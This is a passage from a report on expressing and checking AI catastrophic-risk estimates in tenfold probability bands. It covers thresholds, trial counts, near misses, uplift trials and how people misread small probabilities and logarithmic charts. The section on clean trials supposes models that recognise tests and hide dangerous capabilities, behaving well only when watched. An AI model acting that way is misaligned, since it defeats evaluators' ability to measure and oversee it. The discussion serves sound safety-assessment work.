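Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a more realistic example of an estimate above a limit. They consider the extra cybercrime losses if the public could use a model capable of carrying out a complete attack on a company network. Their central figures imply about $67 billion a year, compared with a benchmark of $1 billion. The result scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, the extra losses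 would be about $13 billion, so the tenfold uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. If only vetted customers had access, whether losses exceeded the benchmark would depend on assumptions about how well the vetting works. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and acknowledge that the benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, not yearly totals.

### When the limit falls inside the band

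The band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 crosses a limit of 1 in 2,000. If someone knows only the band and treats every position on the logarithmic scale as equally likely, there is a 30% chance that the risk is above the limit. The organisation should choose a rule for this case before it sees the estimate.

The simplest rule is to act on the upper edge of the band, treating the risk as 1 in 1,000 and refusing to release the model. The refusal would be a mistake seven times in ten, but it is still the better choice if wrongly releasing a model would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly holding one back (0.7 ÷ 0.3). That condition is easy to meet when the harm can't be reversed. The rule is harder to defend when the limit is close to the top of the band. Only 4% of the band is above a limit of 1 in 1,100, so a wrong release would have to do about 23 times as much harm to justify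 refusing.

Gathering more evidence is better when a feasible study could narrow the band enough to show whether the risk is above or below the limit. The organisation must also decide what to do with the model during the study, because keeping it on sale for a two-year study in effect means accepting the risk for two years.

A safety margin requires the estimate to be below the limit by a certain factor. With a margin of three, the middle of the band, about 1 in 3,200, counts as roughly 1 in 1,050, and the model fails. The assessor can base the margin on her uncertainty. In the cyber example, her 90% range extends a factor of 13 either side of the median, so a margin of 13 gives the same answer as using the 95th percentile. Applying both that margin and the 95th percentile would count the same uncertainty twice. But a margin can also allow for things outside her calculation. The Code requires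 the margin to account for possible improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. Caputo and colleagues want larger margins where measurement is poorer and where the risk tier is higher.

The decision can have more than two outcomes. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, under a principle used in many industries, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. Intermediate steps like these suit bands because they reduce the effect of a slightly wrong estimate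 on what the company must do.

### Limits at the edge of a band

If a limit sits at the edge of a band, for example at 1 in 1,000, no band crosses it, so every estimate near the limit becomes a clear pass or a clear fail. This gives the assessor a reason to round down. Suppose her five factors multiply to 0.00125 a year, which fails. If she lowers each factor by 5%, the product falls to 0.00097, which passes. A reviewer would have little reason to object to any one of those changes, and she may not notice that she is rounding down each time.

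Moving the limit to the middle of a band doesn't remove the temptation to nudge an estimate down. If the organisation judges a model by the upper edge of its band, the model then has to fall in the next band down to pass, so the upper edge of that lower band becomes the real limit. A safety margin also moves the line, but it makes an estimate nudged across that line less likely to hide an unacceptable risk.

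Koessler and colleagues expect numeric limits to encourage artificially low estimates, and they suggest using outside assessors or having a different person estimate each step of a scenario. Someone who estimates only how often attackers get into a network can't easily tell what answer would bring the total under the limit.

### How many clean tests a low band needs

Suppose an AI agent has a fixed probability p of failing dangerously on each task. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

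upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Claim, per task | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
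| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

It is easy to conclude too much from a small sample. Anterola and colleagues list how often AI models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. For two models that failed in all ten attempts, they give a success rate below 5%, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. For another model that succeeded twice in ten attempts, they correctly give a range of roughly 3% to 56%, which is wider than a tenfold band.

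One proposal is to require stricter safeguards once the lower end of a model's range is above zero. With the proposal's method, a single success raises the lower end above zero, so the rule is no stricter than waiting for one success. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have no successes in ten trials, and so avoid the stricter safeguards, 60% of the time.

The 3 ÷ n rule also depends on several assumptions:

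- **The trials are independent.** If the 30,000 tasks are 100 rewordings each of 300 basic tasks, and the agent treats all rewordings alike, the developer has only 300 separate trials and can claim no better than 1 in 100.
- **The tests resemble real use.** Attackers may find inputs that the test set lacks, and the amount of computing matters too. In the network attack tests, models did better when they could process more text, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.
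- **The testers notice every failure.** If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles.
- **The system stays the same.** A developer that finds a failure and fixes it has to start counting again, with new tasks, because it may have fitted the fix to the old ones.

Models that recognise tests undermine this kind of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound rises by a whole band, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. More trials of the same kind can't fix this, because the developer doesn't know how many of them the model recognises. Less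 recognisable tests and monitoring of real use would help more.

Even perfect tests can't directly support a low yearly band for a catastrophe. If an agent does a million tasks a year and any of them could cause the catastrophe, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year requires a failure rate below 1 in 10 billion per task. Showing this would take 30 billion clean trials. Testing is more useful for the individual steps in a scenario. A developer can show with 300 clean trials that a safeguard lets through fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of a given kind, and use that figure in a larger estimate.

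### Near misses and forecasts that resolve sooner

An estimate of a rare catastrophe usually implies something about more common events. Suppose an assessor puts the risk at 1 in 3,000 a year and believes that the last safeguard stops 99 out of 100 attacks that reach it. She should then expect a near miss, an attack that only the last safeguard stops, about once in 30 years. If two happen in one year, she has probably made a mistake, because her figures put the chance of that at about 1 in 1,800. Two near misses in a year are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 0.24 to 7.2 a year. If the safeguard is as good as she thinks, even the low end implies a catastrophe about once in 410 years, a risk above her original band.

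Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms for this purpose, and the Code requires developers to review their safety frameworks after certain near misses. Caputo and colleagues expect the method to work best for cyberattacks, because attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones and because organisations already report many incidents. It is less promising for loss of control, where the first visible failure might be irrecoverable. The count also depends on how well a developer monitors for near misses, so better monitoring will find more of them even if nothing has become more dangerous.

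Forecasts of AI progress provide another check, because many resolve within a few years. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also made near-term forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute later scored. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

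This result supports only a small change to an estimate of extinction risk. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally, and who thinks that skill on this question carries over to extinction risk, should now give the experts a weight of about 79%. This raises the weighted average of the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 1.7% to 2.4%, which is in the same tenfold band. Even that may be too much, since the tournament found no meaningful link between near-term accuracy and long-term risk forecasts. The resolved questions are better evidence about when AI will reach a given level of ability. An assessor whose low band depends on AI staying below some level until 2040 should check how her earlier forecasts of that ability turned out.

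### What a trial of uplift can show

Uplift is one of the few inputs to a risk estimate that researchers can measure by experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

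The difference was not statistically significant, but the true uplift could still be well above or below one. The interval runs from a quarter of the success rate without the AI to two and a half times that rate, a span of about an order of magnitude. Only nine people completed the tasks, and a trial this small would miss a true doubling more often than detect it. If completion rates stayed near 6%, researchers would need roughly 500 participants to narrow the interval to a factor of two either way.

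The top of the interval matters most for a risk band. Suppose the risk without AI is 1 in 2,000 a year and depends entirely on novices completing these tasks. An uplift of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, but an uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval, raises it to about 1 in 760, which is in the next band. An assessor who enters "no uplift" because the trial found no significant difference ignores that possibility. She should enter the interval and widen it, because the models in the trial date from mid-2025 and newer ones may help more.

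### Updating by powers of ten

Assessors can revise a band without redoing the whole estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the harm will occur ÷ chance of the evidence if it won't)

Suppose the risk is 1 in 3,000 and a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if the harm will occur as if it won't. The odds go from 1:2,999 to 10:2,999, and the new probability is about 1 in 301. For small probabilities, a factor of ten in the evidence moves the risk up one tenfold band, and a factor of 100 moves it up two. This shortcut fails for large probabilities, because the same warning sign would raise a 30% risk to 81%, not 300%.

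In the invented sabotage rating above, the developer made this kind of promise by saying that one confirmed attempt outside testing would raise the risk by at least one band. In effect, the developer claimed that such an attempt is at least ten times as likely if serious sabotage is coming as if it isn't. A critic can dispute that ratio before any attempt happens.

Seeing no warning sign usually changes a risk band less than seeing one does. Suppose a sign would appear in half the cases where the harm is coming and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of harm by ten. Not seeing it multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the risk by less than a third of a band. The sign would have to appear in about 90% of the cases where the harm is coming for its absence to lower the risk by a full band. A year without warning signs therefore supports a lower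 band only if the developer has good reason to think it would have seen one if the harm were coming.

The biology trial is also weaker evidence than it appears from its headline. Its result is roughly two and a half times as likely if AI gives no uplift as it is if AI doubles the success rate. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should now put about 72% on no uplift and 28% on a doubling.

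Factors from separate pieces of evidence multiply only if the pieces are independent. Two incident reports that each justify a factor of ten raise a risk by two bands if they describe different incidents. If both describe the same incident, the second report adds almost nothing, and the risk should go up by one band.

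## How policymakers and the public read logarithmic scales and very small probabilities

A band helps only readers who can tell it apart from the bands above and below it. Most people rarely deal with probabilities under 1%, and their answers and reactions can depend heavily on the wording, notation or graphics used to present the number.

### One survey, two answers

According to the report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also put questions from the tournament to a public sample of 912 college graduates. Respondents answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

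The institute then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the probability of each catastrophe as "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These estimates are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first ones, or nearly six orders of magnitude. On the PRA for AI scale, the AI estimate would move from LL-7 to LL-1.

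The respondents' answer in the second survey isn't obviously better than their answer in the first. Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, 1 in a million over the next century, is more than ten times the second survey's median for all causes together. The respondents may have firmer views about the relative sizes of risks, since their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

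The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also added examples, and either change can move an estimate. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, asked people to estimate unlikely hazards on different response scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not reduce that effect, though it did tend to bring down gross overestimates of rare events. To measure how much each change contributed to the drop in the extinction survey, the institute would need to randomly assign people to four groups, using percentages or odds, each with and without examples.

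Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that when the Forecasting Research Institute removed the rarest examples from its list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", regardless of the number there. Percentages can produce the opposite mistake. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

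At the time of that interview, the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or experts, so the survey doesn't show that the experts' 3% for AI extinction comes from the percentage format. People who have spent months writing and defending their reasons are probably less sensitive to the wording. But the public's AI estimate fell 600,000-fold, and even a 600-fold drop would turn 3% into 1 in 20,000. An organisation that asks experts for bands can easily check for this effect by giving half of them percentages and half odds, then publishing both medians.

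### The "1 in X" effect

Format also affects how people read a probability that someone else has estimated. In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people saw the same number as riskier when it was written as "x in 100" than as a percentage, by 11 percentage points. The difference was 13 points for "x in 1000" and 30 points for "1 in x". The smallest risk tested was 0.1%, and the gap may have been narrowing there, so the effect could be weaker for the rare events that AI assessors put in low bands.

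One possible explanation, from *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, is that the "1" evokes emotion by bringing to mind a single, identifiable case. The paper cites an earlier finding that people judged psychiatric patients more dangerous when they read that ten in every 100 would commit violence than when they read of a 10% chance.

This does not necessarily contradict the extinction survey, where odds produced much lower estimates. If "1 in 100" feels riskier than "1%", a person who wants to express only slight concern has to choose a larger X in "1 in X". That could explain why the estimates were lower, though hardly why the difference was so large.

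The "1 in X" format also makes risks harder to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that readers who see "1 in 500" beside "1 in 700" may think the second is more likely. It advises against comparing risks with different denominators. For probabilities below 1%, it suggests that frequencies such as "2 in 10,000" may be more useful than percentages with decimals.

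Suppose a report covers three risks of 1 in 20, 1 in 700 and 1 in 40,000. With a denominator of 100,000, they become 5,000, 143 and 2.5. Readers can easily rank those numbers and see that the first is 35 times the second. However, the most likely risk gets an awkwardly large number, so a report that covers many orders of magnitude should add a percentage for risks above 1%.

*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people who read only a verbal description thought side effects were more likely, and estimated their likelihood less accurately, than people who read both words and numbers. The difference was larger for low probabilities.

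### Telling tiny probabilities apart

Readers may react in the same way to probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, even if an assessor worked hard to decide between them. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman tested this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001) with descriptions of a chemical plant that might have a fatal accident. People had trouble judging how much safer one plant was than another when the probabilities were this low. They became sensitive to the difference only when the researchers gave them fairly rich context, such as descriptions of car accident risks at different points on the probability scale.

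*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) says that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. It adds that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat every forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%. A regulator who followed that rule would act on a risk 1,000 times higher than the forecast, and assessors would gain nothing by using the lowest bands.

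Comparisons with more familiar risks can help in individual cases. During the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably deadlier and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison cut her error from a factor of more than 20 to 1.4. He added that nobody yet knew whether this works on average.

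A risk ladder extends the idea by listing many risks in order, so that readers can see where an unfamiliar one falls. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* reproduces a ladder for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. It matches each radon level to the cancer risk from smoking a number of cigarettes a day. Smokers and non-smokers may perceive that comparison differently. A ladder for AI risks could have the same problem if it compared them to events that people fear or enjoy to different degrees.

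Ladders also help people less with making estimates than with reading them. Persoskie and Downs found no evidence that ladders or comparison risks made people's numeric estimates agree better with their ratings on other scales. Comparison risks spread the answers over a wider range, which may look as if people were telling risks apart better, even if their answers were no more accurate.

### What people see in a logarithmic graph

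Designers usually use a logarithmic axis to show several bands in one chart. On this axis, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 deaths is as tall as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000, and many readers miss that the second adds ten times as many deaths.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned about 2,000 US residents to see the country's COVID-19 deaths on a linear or a logarithmic graph, then asked in which of two periods deaths had increased more. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group. The gap was wider for an invented disease, which nobody had background knowledge of. The published regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered that question correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the logarithmic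 group were probably judging by the steepness of the line, which on a logarithmic graph can flatten while deaths are still accelerating.

The people who saw the logarithmic graph also did not realise that they had misread it. In a summary of the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), Romano and colleagues report that they were similarly confident to the people who saw the linear graph. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts of total deaths for the following week, with an average of 71,250 compared with the linear group's 63,429. The actual total was 54,256.

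Effects on people's attitudes are much less certain. Romano and colleagues conclude that the choice of scale changed worry and policy preferences. But without statistical adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy questions, and differed only weakly in worry about the health crisis. The policy differences appear after adjusting for other answers, including those to the comprehension questions. Since the graph affected those answers, adjusting for them can create a difference that the graph did not cause.

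In a Canadian experiment, reported in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 people a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. Support for staying at home and expectations about returning to work were essentially the same in all three groups. More than half of the respondents already gave the highest possible support, which left little room for a graph to raise it, and many had probably seen both kinds of graph in the news. Sevi and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. They did not test comprehension, so the result doesn't conflict with the comprehension scores.

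In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, logarithmic graphs led people to see COVID-19 as less dangerous and to support fewer measures against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them. Specialists also have trouble with these scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear graphs.

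People did better with logarithmic graphs in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which asked them to extend a curve that grew by about 31% at each step. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people extend straight lines well. So these graphs suit questions about ratios, such as how many times more likely one risk is than another, but they mislead people about amounts, such as how many more deaths to expect.

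These experiments used epidemic curves, which a chart of AI risk bands doesn't have, but readers could still see two bands one step apart and assume the difference is small. A linear axis would crowd the rare risks together, as on the one-metre ruler. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) calculates that a linear scale on a screen about 1,000 pixels high can't show values more than three orders of magnitude apart. A designer who keeps the logarithmic axis can at least print the full value at each mark. Exponents such as 10⁻⁴ are a poor substitute, since research cited by Sutherland and colleagues found that even engineering students had particular difficulty with them.

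### Better labels for risk matrices

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public to test several ways of making the unequal steps on a risk scale clearer. The participants compared flood risks using the National Risk Register's likelihood bands. The 18 harder questions required them to understand that each step on the scale multiplied the risk. For example, they had to say which of two flood defence projects had reduced the likelihood of flooding more.

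The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared four formats. Average scores barely differed:

| Format | Score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix with rectangular cells | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner | 7.75 |
| Short paragraph of text, no matrix | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the gain was small. People could read the charts well enough to average between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 on basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, but they had trouble judging how much more likely it was.

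In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues told 1,273 people that each risk level was five times the one before. Half saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. People answered an average of 42% of questions correctly with the ordinary labels and 58% with the geometric ones. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read straight off the geometric labels.

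Good labels helped people reading text as well as those reading a matrix. People who read a paragraph with geometric labels and a separate key scored 10.91, slightly above those who saw either matrix with the same labels and key. Moving the key onto the axes made no overall difference, though it seemed to help people reading a matrix and hurt people reading text, perhaps because the sentences became too dense.

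When participants could reduce either the likelihood or the impact of a flood by one level at the same cost, they slightly preferred to reduce the impact, choosing it about 55% of the time in the first experiment. Neither experiment found a format that changed this preference.

PRA for AI's likelihood levels are numbered much like the ordinary labels in the experiment. A reader could easily think that LL-6 is 1.5 times as likely as LL-4, when it is 100 times as likely. Relabelling LL-1 to LL-8 as 1, 10, 100 and so on would end at 10 million, far beyond the 625 that Sutherland and colleagues tested. Printing the probability beside each level, such as "1 to 10 in 10,000", would also show how far apart the levels are, and would tell readers how likely each one is.

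### How national security officials respond to numbers

Vague words have misled officials, who are often wary of numeric probabilities. In 1961, US military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the officer responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, he believed that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder.

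*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who read numeric assessments were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who read verbal ones. This contradicts the common worry that a number will make a decision maker too sure of a guess.

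Numbers caused more problems for the people making estimates than for those reading them. Using numbers made participants more overconfident in their own estimates, especially the least accurate participants. An organisation that introduces numeric bands therefore has more reason to train its assessors than to keep the numbers from ministers.

These experiments support replacing "likely" with a number more strongly than they support any particular way of presenting 1 in 100,000. An official who handles a 60% chance of success sensibly may still struggle to distinguish two catastrophes whose probabilities differ a hundredfold. Few studies have tested officials on logarithmic probability scales, and the ecologists' results suggest that professional experience may not be enough.

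### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Torino scale

Scientists have designed scales so that the public doesn't have to interpret tiny probabilities. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed one for all kinds of events. Astronomers already had one for asteroids, the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy.

In late December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres across with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. A month later the estimated probability passed 1%, and the asteroid moved up to level 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, on 18 February 2025, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate halved the next day. By 24 February it was 0.004%, and the rating was back at 0.

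It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly fall as astronomers learn more about the orbit, although people following the news could easily think the astronomers had changed their minds. Suppose an asteroid will cross a line 1 million kilometres long and is equally likely to cross it at any point. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and covers about 1.3% of the line, so its chance of being hit is about 1.3%. New observations then rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the remaining half, its chance of being hit doubles to about 2.5%, and otherwise it drops to zero. The two outcomes are equally likely.

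The Torino scale partly helped with this. The official description of level 3 says that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0, which prepares readers for the usual outcome. But for an object capable only of local destruction, level 3 covers every probability from 1% to near certainty, because the next level that applies is 8, for a certain collision. The rating therefore stayed at 3 while the probability tripled, and people could see the change only in the percentage, which NASA published alongside the rating.

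AI developers could, as asteroid ratings do, include a forecast of how a risk rating may change. More telescope observations reliably reduce uncertainty about an asteroid's orbit, but more tests of an AI model may leave the risk as uncertain as before, especially if the model can recognise a test. Developers should not promise that a rating will soon settle unless they can name the evidence that would settle it.

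### A reporting format

Suppose an assessor has estimated the risk of a costly AI-assisted cyberattack and wants to report it to ministers and the public. With invented figures, she might write:

> We estimate a chance of between 1 and 10 in 10,000 that, during 2027, attackers will use this AI system in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage in this country. For comparison, the chance of getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses is about 2 in 10,000. Of the 20 experts we asked, 3 chose a lower range, 11 chose this one, 5 chose 10 to 100 in 10,000, and 1 chose a higher range.

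All the probabilities have the same denominator, so readers can compare them directly. Each number is in the same sentence as its event and time span. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends similar practices for medical risks.

Runs of coin tosses, suggested earlier as reference examples, also suit a public report because nobody dreads them. A comparison with road deaths would be more vivid, and the chemical plant experiments suggest that vivid context helps. But readers might then argue about whether a risk they accept when driving is like one an AI company imposes on them. The assessor should not show her experts the comparison until they have given their estimates, because some of them might copy it.

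The experimental support for each part varies:

| Part of the report | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed denominator | Good: people misjudge "1 in X" figures with different denominators | Most tests used health risks above 1 in 1,000 |
| Numeric edges of the band | Good for adding numbers to words | Little testing of tenfold ranges for rare events |
| One comparison | Mixed: it can correct large overestimates but can also anchor answers | One comparison may be too little context |
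| Time span and event | Guidance from medical communication | No direct test on AI risks |
| Spread of expert views | No direct test | Readers may conclude that nobody knows anything |

A developer could fill some of these gaps before publishing by randomly showing people either this paragraph or its usual wording, then asking which of two risks is larger, by how much, and over what period. About 150 people per version would usually be enough to detect a difference on one question as large as the rise from 42% to 58% that geometric labels produced.
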